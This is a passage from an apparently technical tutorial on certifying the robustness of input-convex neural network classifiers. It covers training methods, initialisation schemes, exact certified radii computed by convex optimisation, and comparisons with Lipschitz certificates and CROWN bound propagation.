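Siahkoohi's remedy, the lift, keeps softplus but changes its input. The free number u becomes the sum of a learned constant and the output of a second network, which reads the current training batch. This makes u fluctuate from batch to batch, and the fluctuation is linked to the gradient because both come from the same batch. Siahkoohi shows, with machine-checked proofs, that this link adds a term to the variance of the weight's updates. If the added terms are positive overall, a stalled weight escapes sooner than under plain softplus, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are. In theory, the lift also has no advantage on the shoulder over projection, which never shrinks the gradient.

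After training, the second network processes a fixed reference set once, and the resulting weights are then fixed. This leaves an ordinary input-convex network of the original size, so a lifted network with a single score supports the same certificates as any other input-convex network.

The lift's clearest gains came from a task other than classification. Siahkoohi trained convex networks to reproduce four one-dimensional probability distributions, with 30 random seeds for each. The median error, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, ranged from 0.012 to 0.027 with the lift, from 0.073 to 0.140 with softplus, and from 0.038 to 0.139 with projection. In tasks where few weights reached the shoulder, the lift and softplus performed similarly.

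Siahkoohi also compared the lift, softplus, projection and the exp(w − 5) rule on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network had three hidden layers of 800 exponential linear units and no batch normalisation. Training with each method lasted at most 40 epochs, or passes through the data, and used no shifted or mirrored copies of the images. Siahkoohi chose each method's learning rate from three candidates using the first seed, then ran five seeds per method. For each seed, all four methods started from essentially the same hidden weights.

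The lift had the highest median test accuracy and beat the exp(w − 5) rule on four of the five seeds. This is weak evidence, since a method that was only equally good would win at least four of five about 19% of the time. The training and validation curves of the lift, softplus and projection overlapped. Accuracies were lower than the 69.9% that Sivaprasad and colleagues obtained with the same layout but more training and augmented images. The jump in the exp(w − 5) rule may have slowed its training, because the size of the jump, exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067, is about 45 times the median starting weight in this network. A variant, exp(w − 8.8), reduces the jump to that median. It trained as fast as projection but also lost to the lift on four of five seeds.

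The tangent-based certificate doesn't apply to any of these CIFAR-10 networks, because they pick the highest of ten convex scores. Whether the ranking holds for a single convex score is an open question. Projection is a reasonable first choice for a certified classifier, since it is the simplest method and the lift's measured advantage in classification is small.

### Choosing the starting weights

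Standard schemes draw the starting weights from a distribution centred on zero, commonly with variance 2/N for a ReLU layer with N inputs. The positive and negative terms in each unit's weighted sum largely cancel, and signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer.

Nonnegative weights have a positive average unless they are all zero. ReLU outputs are also nonnegative, so the terms in each unit's sum cannot cancel. In a layer with 800 inputs, setting the negative half of the standard initial weights to zero leaves an average weight of 0.02. Each unit's sum is then about 16 times the average input, and three such layers multiply the signal by about 4,000. The units' outputs also become similar, because every unit sums the same inputs with nonnegative weights.

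Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, derive starting weights and biases meant to keep the mean, variance and correlation of the units steady across layers. The negative biases cancel the positive mean. The correlation cannot be zero, since that would require weights that average zero, and a correlation of 1 would make all the units identical, so Hoedt and Klambauer chose ½. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, which produces many tiny positive values and a few large ones. For 800 inputs, their formulas give weights with a mean of 0.0023 and a median of 0.00015, and biases of −0.74.

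The scheme helped most in deeper networks. With five hidden layers, convex networks with standard starting weights got stuck at a high loss on CIFAR-10, while those with the new starting weights learned about as well as an ordinary network. Changing only the biases did not fix the problem. The differences were much smaller when Hoedt and Klambauer searched for the best layout and settings for each type of network.

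| Network | Best CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.92% |
| Convex, new starting weights | 55.64% |
| Convex, standard starting weights | 54.74% |
| Convex, standard starting weights and direct connections from the input | 52.47% |

They also predicted whether molecules would test positive in twelve toxicity assays. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random positive molecule scores higher than a random negative one. The average area was 80.6% with the new starting weights and 78.3% with the standard ones. This task is closer to certification than CIFAR-10 classification is, because each assay has its own convex score and yes-or-no decision.

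Hoedt and Klambauer did not obtain good results with convolutional networks, which they attribute to more complicated correlations between units. For their convolutional networks, Pfrommer and colleagues drew the constrained weights uniformly from 0 to 0.005 in convolutions and from 0 to 0.003 in fully connected layers. A 3×3 convolution over 16 channels has 144 weights per output, averaging 0.0025, so its output starts at about 0.36 times the average input instead of many times larger. Pfrommer and colleagues found that this simple rule of thumb stabilised training, and called for a more principled scheme.

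Siahkoohi later found that a convex network for reconstructing images did not train at all with the Hoedt–Klambauer scheme and softplus. One likely reason is that the scheme makes most weights tiny. With 800 inputs, over 99% of them start below 0.05, where softplus is nearly flat. That cannot be the whole explanation, because softplus trained normally with the same scheme in the CIFAR-10 comparison. A defender who uses softplus should still check early in training that the loss is falling.

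### Penalising the gradient

The certified radius is the score divided by the dual norm of its gradient, but cross-entropy depends only on the score. Suppose two networks both give an example a score of 2, with gradients whose dual norms are 4 and 1. Their losses are equal, but their radii are 0.5 and 2. To favour the second network, Pfrommer and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian with respect to its inputs. For a single score, the Jacobian is the gradient, and its Frobenius norm is the ℓ2 norm.

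A network could reduce the penalty by scaling its score down, but that would leave every radius unchanged. Cross-entropy discourages this because smaller scores on correctly classified examples raise the loss. Together, the two terms favour a high score with a small gradient. The penalty also helps in norms other than ℓ2. A gradient's largest absolute entry is at most its ℓ2 norm, so a small ℓ2 norm guarantees a good ℓ1 radius. The guarantee is weaker for the ℓ∞ radius because the sum of the absolute entries can exceed the ℓ2 norm by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs.

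| Dataset | λ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 cats and dogs | 0.0075 |
| MNIST 3 and 8 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST shirts | 0.01 |
| Malimg malware | 0.075 |

Pfrommer and colleagues trained the cat and dog classifier with a range of λ values, including zero. Larger values gave larger radii and lower clean accuracy, until further increases brought little benefit. They describe the accuracy lost at their chosen settings as minimal. The right λ depends on the data and the scale of the inputs, so these values are only starting points for a search.

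### Underfitting

The main practical problem is that training leaves many examples misclassified, even when a convex score could classify all of them correctly. The clearest case is CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, where the reconstruction test proves that a convex score can perfectly fit the unaugmented training images with either animal protected, yet the trained networks misclassified about a quarter of those images. The table compares these results with those of Sivaprasad and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that convex networks resist overfitting.

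| Task | Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats (protected) and dogs | one convex score | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Dogs (protected) and cats | one convex score | 77.2% | 63.9% |
| All ten classes | ten convex scores | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| All ten classes | ordinary | 98.0% | 63.8% |

In the ten-class task, the ordinary network memorised its training images and did worse on new ones, while the convex network's accuracy was only about 3 percentage points lower on new images. When Sivaprasad and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one, the ordinary network still reached 100% training accuracy, but the convex one stayed at 10%, the level of guessing. With a fifth of the labels randomised, a convex convolutional network finished with a test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 76.3% for its ordinary counterpart. Resistance to memorising is useful when labels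 are unreliable, as they often are for spam and malware.

The cat and dog networks did not show the same benefit. They fitted the training data poorly, and their accuracy was still 13 to 16 points lower on the test images. Part of that drop may come from the threshold, which Pfrommer and colleagues set to balance the two classes' test accuracies. They also trained these networks without augmentation, whereas Sivaprasad and colleagues used it. Hoedt and Klambauer did not see the reported generalisation benefits in their own convex networks either.

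The ten-class results also come from a more flexible kind of classifier, since picking the highest of ten convex scores allows nonconvex boundaries. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested a single convex score too, on separating CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles. Its training and test accuracy were almost the same, but it was less accurate than an ordinary network, which reached 89.6%. Accuracy approached that level as they added more convex networks, with another network choosing among them for each image. This choice makes the overall score nonconvex, so the combination loses the certificate.

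The optimiser may be only partly responsible for the poor fit to cats and dogs, because a convolutional network this small may be unable to fit every image whatever its weights. The existence proof allows a network of any size, but the convolutions in this one contain only about 15,000 weights. The one-layer network built from separating planes has 5,000 units with 3,072 weights each, or about 15 million. Training also trades accuracy against the Jacobian penalty, so setting λ to zero is a sensible first step for anyone aiming for a perfect fit.

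Design changes can reduce underfitting. In the ten-class task, Sivaprasad and colleagues found that a convex ReLU network reached a training accuracy of 46.8% without direct connections from the input and 62.8% with them. Their own design reached 73.3% without those connections. It used exponential linear units, a wider first layer, slower decay of the learning rate, and whitening, which centres the inputs and removes correlations between them. Whitening is affine, so the score remains convex in the original pixels. But it changes distances, so the defender has to take the gradient with respect to the original pixels before computing a radius.

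In 2023, Pfrommer and colleagues posed the open problem of perfectly fitting the unaugmented cats and dogs data, and no solution appears to have been published since. The Hoedt–Klambauer starting weights and the lift both address training difficulties that may be preventing a perfect fit, but neither was tested on this task in the work that introduced it. A solution would show that training can find a perfect fit, but would not by itself improve accuracy on new images.

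### Checks before issuing certificates

An accurate network can still violate the certificate's conditions, so the defender should check that the saved model meets them before reporting any radius.

1. **Minimum hidden weight.** The smallest entry in every constrained matrix and filter must be at least zero. The first layer and the direct connections from the input are exempt. Pfrommer and colleagues describe projecting after each gradient step in one place and after each epoch in another. Either works if a projection follows the last update, but a copy saved partway through an epoch may contain negative weights.

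2. **Normalisation scales.** After the first activation, every batch normalisation scale must be nonnegative too. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that their networks kept their desirable properties even without this constraint, but those properties concerned accuracy and generalisation, not certificates.

3. **Evaluation mode.** The software must use the stored means and standard deviations for batch normalisation, and switch off dropout, which disables random units during training and so makes the score depend on chance. With the lift, the defender must also fix the weights before certifying anything.

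A final test can catch mistakes in the code that these inspections miss. For pairs of inputs x and y, the defender checks that the score at y is on or above the tangent at x, apart from rounding error. In the earlier one-input network whose hidden weight changed from 3 to −3, the score at x = −1 is 5 and the slope is 1. Convexity would therefore require a score of at least 9 at x = 3, but the actual score there is 0. One such failure proves that the score is not convex, but passing on any number of pairs does not prove convexity, so this test cannot replace the check on the weights.

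## Computing the exact radius by convex optimisation

The closed-form radius is a lower bound, and the true distance to the unprotected region can be larger. If the score is convex in the input itself, a defender can compute that distance, the exact radius, by solving

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0.

The norm is convex and the changes δ that meet the constraint form a convex set, so every local minimum is global. The solution is the smallest change that evades the classifier. If no δ meets the constraint, the classifier flags every input and the radius is infinite. Unlike the closed-form radius, the exact radius does not depend on the shape of the score outside the unprotected region.

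### The program for a ReLU network

For a ReLU network, linear inequalities can express the constraint on the score. The solver chooses δ and one number for every hidden neuron, collected layer by layer in z₁, …, zₖ:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to

z₁ ≥ V₀(x + δ) + b₀

zᵢ₊₁ ≥ Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢ(x + δ) + bᵢ for i = 1, …, k − 1

zᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, k

Wₖzₖ + Vₖ(x + δ) + bₖ ≤ 0

Amos and colleagues used the same inequalities to minimise a network's output. A ReLU returns the larger of zero and its weighted input, but the inequalities only require each neuron's value to be at least that large, so a solver may choose values that are too high.

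Because the hidden weights are nonnegative, this doesn't change which δ are feasible. If the values in one layer are at least the true outputs, then the weighted inputs to the next layer are at least the true ones, and so on up to the score. The last constraint therefore puts an upper limit on a quantity that is never below the true score, so every feasible δ evades the classifier. Conversely, if δ evades the classifier, the network's true outputs satisfy every constraint.

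*Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) proves a version of this result and gives a general condition for it. The inequalities are exact if a higher network output never improves the objective or helps satisfy a constraint. An upper limit on the score meets this condition.

With a negative hidden weight, the solver can lower the score by setting a neuron above its true output. For example, the nonconvex score from earlier, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(−x1), is 3 at (1, 3). The solver can leave the input unchanged and set both neurons to 3, which makes the computed score 0. It would then report a radius of 0, although the true ℓ1 distance is 2. The standard remedy adds a binary variable for each neuron to record whether it is off or on. Solving the resulting mixed-integer program can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

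*DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) avoids these on-off variables by writing an ordinary network's output as one convex function minus another. It represents the first function with the same two inequalities per neuron and replaces the second with its tangent, which it updates at each step. If no hidden weight is negative, the second function is zero and the representation is exact. Otherwise the search is only local, so it could find a change that evades a classifier but could not prove that no smaller one exists.

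The norm determines the type of program. For ℓ∞, the solver minimises a single number t subject to −t ≤ δᵢ ≤ t for every i. For ℓ1, each δᵢ has its own limit tᵢ, and the solver minimises their sum. Both are linear programs. For ℓ2, the solver minimises the sum of the squares of the δᵢ, which is a quadratic program, and the radius is the square root of the minimum. For the MNIST network described earlier, with 784 inputs and 250 hidden neurons, the ℓ2 program has 1,034 variables.

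A defender can also add linear constraints on the attacker, such as keeping pixels between 0 and 1 or leaving certain features unchanged. These constraints can only increase the radius.

### Exact radii for the two-input example

For the running example, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) − 1, the program at (1, 3) gives the following radii.

| Norm | Closed-form radius | Exact radius | A nearest unprotected input |
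|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.5 | 2 | (−1, 3) |
| ℓ2 | 1.34 | √2, about 1.41 | (0, 2) |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) |

The gaps in ℓ1 and ℓ2 arise because the second ReLU switches off once x1 turns negative. In ℓ1, lowering x1 from 1 to 0 reduces the score from 3 to 1, but the score then falls half as fast, so reaching zero takes another full unit.

The exact values can be proved without a solver. The first ReLU is at least x1 + x2 − 1 and the second is at least zero, so the score is at least x1 + x2 − 2 everywhere. Every unprotected input lies in the half-space x1 + x2 ≤ 2. The sum is 4 at (1, 3), and lowering it by 2 takes a change of at least 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. The inputs in the table lie at exactly these distances and have a score of zero, so no radius can be larger.

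If the attacker could change only x1, the nearest unprotected input would be (−1, 3) in every norm, and the ℓ∞ radius would double to 2.

### How a dual solution checks the answer

The half-space argument extends to any input-convex ReLU network. Liu, Hu and Peng show that lower bounds on the score come from assigning each neuron a multiplier. Let mᵢ be the list of multipliers for hidden layer i. The multipliers must satisfy, entry by entry,

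0 ≤ mₖ ≤ Wₖᵀ and 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ Wᵢᵀmᵢ₊₁ for i = k − 1, …, 1,

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Then for every input y,

g(y) ≥ Vₖy + bₖ + m₁·(V₀y + b₀) + … + mₖ·(Vₖ₋₁y + bₖ₋₁).

The proof works backwards from the score. Replacing the weights Wₖ with the smaller mₖ cannot raise the score, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Replacing each output in the last hidden layer with its weighted input cannot raise the score either, because a ReLU's output is never below its weighted input. The resulting expression has nonnegative weights on the previous layer, and the same two steps apply there.

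The right-hand side is an affine function of y. If it has value c > 0 at x and slope s, then c/‖s‖∗ is a certified radius, by the same reasoning as for the tangent. In the example, the multipliers (1, 1) give the tangent at (1, 3), with value 3 and slope (2, 1). The multipliers (1, 0) switch the second neuron off and give x1 + x2 − 2, with value 2 and slope (1, 1). Backpropagation at x finds the multipliers whose bound is highest at x, but another choice may have a lower value and a much gentler slope, and so certify a larger radius. By linear and quadratic programming duality, the best choice gives the exact radius whenever the unprotected region is not empty.

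Solvers return these multipliers, known as the dual solution, along with δ. They come with a common scale factor, which the defender removes by dividing by the multiplier of the program's last constraint. Two short calculations then check the answer:

1. Run the network on x + δ. If the score is zero or less, the exact radius is at most ‖δ‖.
2. Confirm that the multipliers are within their limits and compute c/‖s‖∗. The exact radius is at least this large.

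If the two numbers agree, their agreement proves the radius without any need to trust the solver. If the solver stopped early, the exact radius lies between them. Solvers work to a tolerance, so some multipliers may be slightly outside their limits. Moving them back inside, starting from the last layer, restores a valid bound. Like the closed-form radius, the calculation still needs outward rounding to be rigorous.

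### Adding tangents one at a time

Amos and colleagues considered their linear program impractical for large networks because standard solvers have to factorise large matrices built from the weights and do not use the fast forward and backward passes that neural-network software provides. For minimising a network's output, they described an alternative that collects tangents at several inputs and uses the highest of them as a lower bound.

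The defender can also use successive tangents to compute the radius. The first tangent gives the closed-form radius and a nearest point in its half-space. If the score at that point is still positive, the defender computes the tangent there, which gives a second half-space that also contains the unprotected region. The defender then finds a nearest point that lies in both half-spaces and repeats the process. The distance found at each step is a valid certified radius and is at least as large as the previous one.

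In the example, the first ℓ2 step leads to (−0.2, 2.4), where the score is 0.2 and the gradient is (1, 1). The tangent there is x1 + x2 − 2. The nearest point in both half-spaces is (0, 2), where the score is zero, so two gradients give the exact radius. A ReLU network has finitely many affine pieces, so the process always ends, but it may take many steps. Amos and colleagues warn that tangent methods of this kind can need as many gradients as there are inputs.

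### Solve times, and when the extra work pays

Recent timings on small networks are encouraging. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira planned food-aid deliveries with a network that predicts the palatability of a basket of 25 foods. They trained the convex network on palatability with its sign reversed, so the requirement for palatable food became an upper limit on a convex output, like the constraint g ≤ 0. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons. With the linear inequalities, each complete planning problem took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to solve.

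Ordinary networks of the same size needed binary variables, and with 50 or more neurons per layer, seven of eight runs reached the one-hour time limit. When Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira gave the convex networks binary variables too, the solver Gurobi still finished every case within 0.12 seconds, because the answer was already correct without requiring these variables to be whole numbers. Unmodified verification software based on mixed-integer programming may therefore run much faster on a convex network.

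A defender who only wants to know whether a particular radius r is valid can instead minimise the score over all changes of size up to r. If the minimum is positive, r is a certified radius. Repeating this test while halving the range of possible radii narrows down the exact value. The method of Liu, Hu and Peng solves this kind of minimisation problem. It looks for a combination of the subgradients at the current input and the limits on the allowed changes that cancels out. If one exists, the minimum has been reached. Otherwise, the method gets a direction in which the score falls.

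This matters because minima of ReLU networks often lie on kinks, where the single gradient that software reports can be misleading. On 24 test functions with minima at kinks, each started from two points, their method succeeded every time and the widely used optimiser L-BFGS never did. In a battery-scheduling task with 12 decision variables, the median time was 3.09 milliseconds, compared with 241 milliseconds for a general solver applied to the full program. But those networks included curved terms, which the fastest version uses. A plain ReLU network has no curvature between its kinks, so the version that ignores curvature is a better guide to performance on such networks. It took 21 milliseconds and solved 96.7% of the problems.

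None of these tests involved thousands of inputs, so they do not show how long an exact radius takes to compute for an image classifier. It makes sense to compute the closed-form radius first and stop if it is large enough. If it is not, one more forward pass, at the nearest point of the half-space, shows whether the exact radius is larger. A score of zero there means that the closed-form radius is exact, as in ℓ∞ at (1, 3). The full calculation is most useful for inputs whose closed-form radius falls just short of the required one, and for checking how conservative the closed-form radii are on a sample of inputs. It also shows the defender the smallest change that would evade the classifier.

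An attacker who knows the weights can also find that evasion by solving the same program. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) shows that an attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions can get close to the smallest evasion when the class to be reached is convex. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of inputs, which is about 10¹⁷ for a 32×32 colour image, so this attack is realistic only for classifiers with few features. The certificate still holds, because it does not rely on the search being difficult.

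### What a feature map changes

With a feature map φ, the constraint becomes g(φ(x + δ)) ≤ 0, which is convex in δ if φ is affine, as in whitening, but generally not otherwise. For non-affine maps, the defender can compute the exact distance in feature space and divide it by the Lipschitz constant of φ. The resulting radius is valid and at least as large as the closed-form radius with the same constant, but it may not be exact.

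The earlier score 1 − (x + |x|)/2 shows why. At x = −2 the features are (−2, 2), and the nearest unprotected point in feature space is (−1, 3), at ℓ∞ distance 1. No input has those features, because |−1| = 1. The true distance is 3. An exact calculation for this map would need a binary variable for the sign of each input coordinate, which would make the problem a mixed-integer program again.

### Certifying the unprotected class

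A radius r is valid for an unprotected input if the score stays at or below zero for every change of size up to r. Checking this means maximising a convex function over a ball, which the linear program cannot do because the solver can raise the score by raising the neurons' values without changing the input. At (−1, 0), where the true score is −1, it could set one neuron to 1 and return a score of zero.

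There is an easier method for ℓ1. An ℓ1 ball is a polytope, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that a convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, so its score is at most the same average of their scores. An ℓ1 ball of radius r in d dimensions has only 2d corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single input number by r. Running the network on all of them shows whether r is valid.

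At (−1, 0), four evaluations are enough to check an ℓ1 radius of 2.

| Corner | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 |

No score is positive, so the radius is valid. It is also exact, because raising x1 any further makes the score positive. When the radius is not known in advance, a binary search along each of the 2d directions finds it. This works because a convex score that starts at or below zero can become positive only once along a straight line. Nelson and colleagues used the same search to attack detectors whose flagged inputs form a convex set. For a 32×32 colour image, testing one radius takes 6,144 forward passes, which a graphics processor can run in batches.

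An ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. In the two-input example there are only four, and the exact ℓ∞ radius at (−1, 0) is 4/3. With 3,072 inputs there are about 10⁹²⁵. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in general, because it could also compute the Lipschitz constant of a sum of ReLUs without biases, which is known to be hard. If f is such a sum and the score is f(x) − c with c positive, the exact radius at the origin is c divided by the Lipschitz constant of f.

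Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, show how hard that constant is to compute. The problem takes polynomial time in ℓ1 but is NP-hard in ℓ∞, so a polynomial-time algorithm for ℓ∞ is unlikely to exist, though the problem remains manageable for large networks with few inputs. They prove that ℓ2 is harder still. Even with one hidden layer of n neurons, the best exact methods take time that grows roughly as n to the power d − 1, and under a standard conjecture no algorithm can do much better.

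For convex scores, "one-sided" therefore refers to how much computation an exact certificate needs, which also depends on the norm. For the protected class, a linear or quadratic program gives exact certificates in all three norms. For the unprotected class, they are practical to compute in ℓ1, but in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ only when there are few inputs. A defender can convert an ℓ1 radius by dividing it by √d for ℓ2 or by d for ℓ∞. At (−1, 0) this gives 1.41 and 1, while the exact values are 1.79 and 1.33. With 3,072 inputs the divisors are about 55 and 3,072, so the converted ℓ∞ radius is usually too small to be useful.

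## How the certificate relates to Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation

Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation are the main deterministic ways to certify non-convex networks. Both limit how far the score can fall when the input changes, as the tangent does for a convex score. On a convex score, a Lipschitz certificate has the same numerator as the closed-form radius and a denominator at least as large. Bound propagation reproduces the tangent for one setting of its free parameters, and other settings can give better bounds.

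### Dividing by a global constant

If the score has Lipschitz constant L in the chosen norm, a change δ moves it by at most L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change for any δ smaller than

|g(x)| / L.

This certificate covers both classes, since L limits how fast the output can rise as well as fall. For networks with one output per class, Brau and colleagues give the ℓ2 radius as the gap between the two highest outputs, divided by √2·L. The factor √2 accounts for a change that lowers the highest output while raising the second-highest.

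In the running example, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) − 1, the largest gradient is (2, 1), so the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L is √5. At (−1, 4) the score is 1, but ReLU(x1) is 0 around that point, so the gradient there is only (1, 1).

| Norm | Closed-form radius | Lipschitz radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

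At (1, 3) the gradient is (2, 1) itself, so the two certificates agree.

For a convex score g, the closed-form radius g(x)/‖s‖∗ is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius g(x)/L, where s is any subgradient at x. Let u be a change of size 1 with s·u = ‖s‖∗. The tangent inequality gives g(x + u) ≥ g(x) + ‖s‖∗, and the Lipschitz condition gives g(x + u) ≤ g(x) + L. Together these give ‖s‖∗ ≤ L, so g(x)/‖s‖∗ ≥ g(x)/L.

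This proof uses the Lipschitz condition only for pairs of inputs that include x. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) defines an anchored Lipschitz constant by fixing one of the two points at x. It can be much smaller than the global constant. For tanh, it is below 0.582 at x = 2, compared with 1 globally. By the same proof, the closed-form radius is also at least as large as the anchored certificate. At (−1, 4) the anchored constant doesn't help, because the score eventually rises at a rate of √5 in some directions. A two-sided constant includes those rises even though they are harmless to a flagged input.

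The gradient is also much easier to compute than the Lipschitz constant. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network is NP-hard in ℓ∞, so in practice a defender would divide by an upper bound, which makes the Lipschitz radius even smaller.

With a feature map φ, the closed-form radius is still at least as large as a certificate that divides by the Lipschitz constant of φ times that of g. However, g(φ(x)) may have a smaller Lipschitz constant than this product, and a certificate that uses the smaller constant can exceed the closed-form radius. For the earlier score 1 − |x1| − |x2| at (0.2, 0.1), the formula with Lip(φ) gave an ℓ1 radius of 0.35. The score has an ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of 1 in the original input, so the Lipschitz certificate gives 0.7, the same as the sharper formula.

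### What Lipschitz networks offer instead

The inequality compares two certificates for the same convex score, so it does not show that a convex network will have larger certified radii than a different network built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

Such networks usually consist of layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. In their review of ten years of this work, Brau and colleagues describe three ways to make the weight matrices orthogonal for this purpose. The first adds a penalty to the training loss, though in practice this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula to compute the weights from unconstrained numbers, much as softplus does for input-convex networks. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. The third uses an optimiser that moves only within the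 set of orthogonal matrices.

With L fixed, the radius depends only on the margin, so training has to enlarge the margin. A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues show an image on which an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified the same image to a radius of about 0.24.

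The main advantage of Lipschitz networks is that they protect every class and allow decision regions of any shape. They can protect the cluster inside a ring, which no input-convex classifier can, by using the score 2 minus the distance from the origin. This score is positive on the cluster, negative on the ring, and has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. More generally, the signed ℓ2 distance to any boundary has a constant of 1, and dividing the distance by that constant gives the exact radius. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every function with that constant on a compact set. The proof covers networks with a single output, which is enough for a two-class score.

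As Pfrommer and colleagues note, the specialised layers in these networks certify only one norm directly, whereas one gradient of a convex score can be used to certify every norm. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds only about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

Brau and colleagues also warn that software can underestimate L. The power method, a common way to find the largest singular value of a weight matrix, approaches that value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one published certifier to make it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. An input-convex network without a feature map avoids the estimation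 problem because its certificate contains no estimated constant.

### Allowing for curvature

Some certificates for nonconvex networks start from the gradient at x, as the closed-form radius does, and then allow for how much the gradient can change. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this approach using lower and upper bounds, m and M, on the network's curvature in every direction. Entesari and colleagues later derived a formula for the radius. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

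g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + s·δ − (K/2)‖δ‖²,

and solving for the distance at which this bound can reach zero gives

r = (√(‖s‖∗² + 2K·g(x)) − ‖s‖∗) / K.

As K shrinks to zero, r approaches g(x)/‖s‖∗, the closed-form radius.

The quadratic term allows for downward bending. A convex score never bends downwards, so m is at least zero and the defender can drop the term, however sharply the score bends upwards. For the toy spam filter x² − 1 at x = 3, the score is 8, the slope is 6 and K is 2, so the curvature formula gives a radius of 1.12. Using convexity raises this to 1.33, and the true distance is 2. The convex certificate also applies to input-convex ReLU networks, which have no finite K because their gradients jump at kinks.

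Singla and Feizi's method solves an optimisation problem and can sometimes prove that it has found the nearest input on the decision boundary. On MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, it did so in 44%, 23% and 20% of cases, respectively. For a convex score, the problem becomes the convex program for the ℓ2 radius, which gives the exact distance to the boundary whenever some input has a negative score.

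### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation certifies one radius at a time. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version.

1. For each neuron, find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its weighted input v over all changes of size up to r.
2. Replace each ReLU with straight lines. If l is at least zero, the ReLU simply returns v, and if u is at most zero, it returns 0. Otherwise, the line a·v lies on or below the ReLU for any slope a between 0 and 1, and the line u(v − l)/(u − l) lies on or above it between l and u.
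3. Work backwards from the score. Where a neuron's output has a positive coefficient, substitute the lower line, and where it has a negative one, substitute the upper line. The result is a linear lower bound on the score.
4. Use Hölder's inequality to find the smallest value of this linear bound within distance r. If it is positive, r is a certified radius.

The lines depend on r, so the defender repeats the test in a binary search for the largest radius that passes.

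The upper lines are what let the method handle nonconvex networks. The earlier score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(−x1) misled the closed-form formula, which gave an ℓ1 radius of 3 at (1, 3) when the true distance was 2. For changes of up to 2, −x1 ranges from −3 to 1, so ReLU(−x1) is at most (3 − x1)/4. The other ReLU stays on. Together these give the lower bound

1.25x1 + x2 − 1.75,

which is 2.5 at (1, 3). An ℓ1 change of 2 can lower it by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, which brings it exactly to zero. At any smaller radius the bound stays positive, so the binary search converges to the correct answer, 2.

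### The closed-form radius as a choice of slopes

In an input-convex network, the hidden weights and the slopes are nonnegative, so every coefficient in step 3 is too, and the upper lines are never used. The lower line a·v is valid for every v, not just between l and u, so the resulting bound on the score holds at all distances. The defender can therefore skip the neuron bounds and the binary search, and get the certified radius by dividing the bound's value at x by the dual norm of its gradient.

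Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN's running time is on the order of m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons, mostly because it has to bound every neuron in every layer. A single backward pass takes far fewer steps, on the order of mn².

Suppose we set each slope to 1 if the neuron is on at x and 0 if it is off. The backward pass then multiplies the same numbers as backpropagation, and the linear bound is the tangent at x. The closed-form radius is therefore the one bound propagation gives when every slope is fixed by the neuron's state at x.

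CROWN's default rule often gives the same a. It sets a to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. In the first hidden layer, the range of v is centred on its value at x, so the rule gives 1 exactly when that value is zero or positive. On an input-convex network with one hidden layer, CROWN's binary search therefore converges to the closed-form radius. In deeper layers, the range may be off-centre, so the two choices of a can differ.

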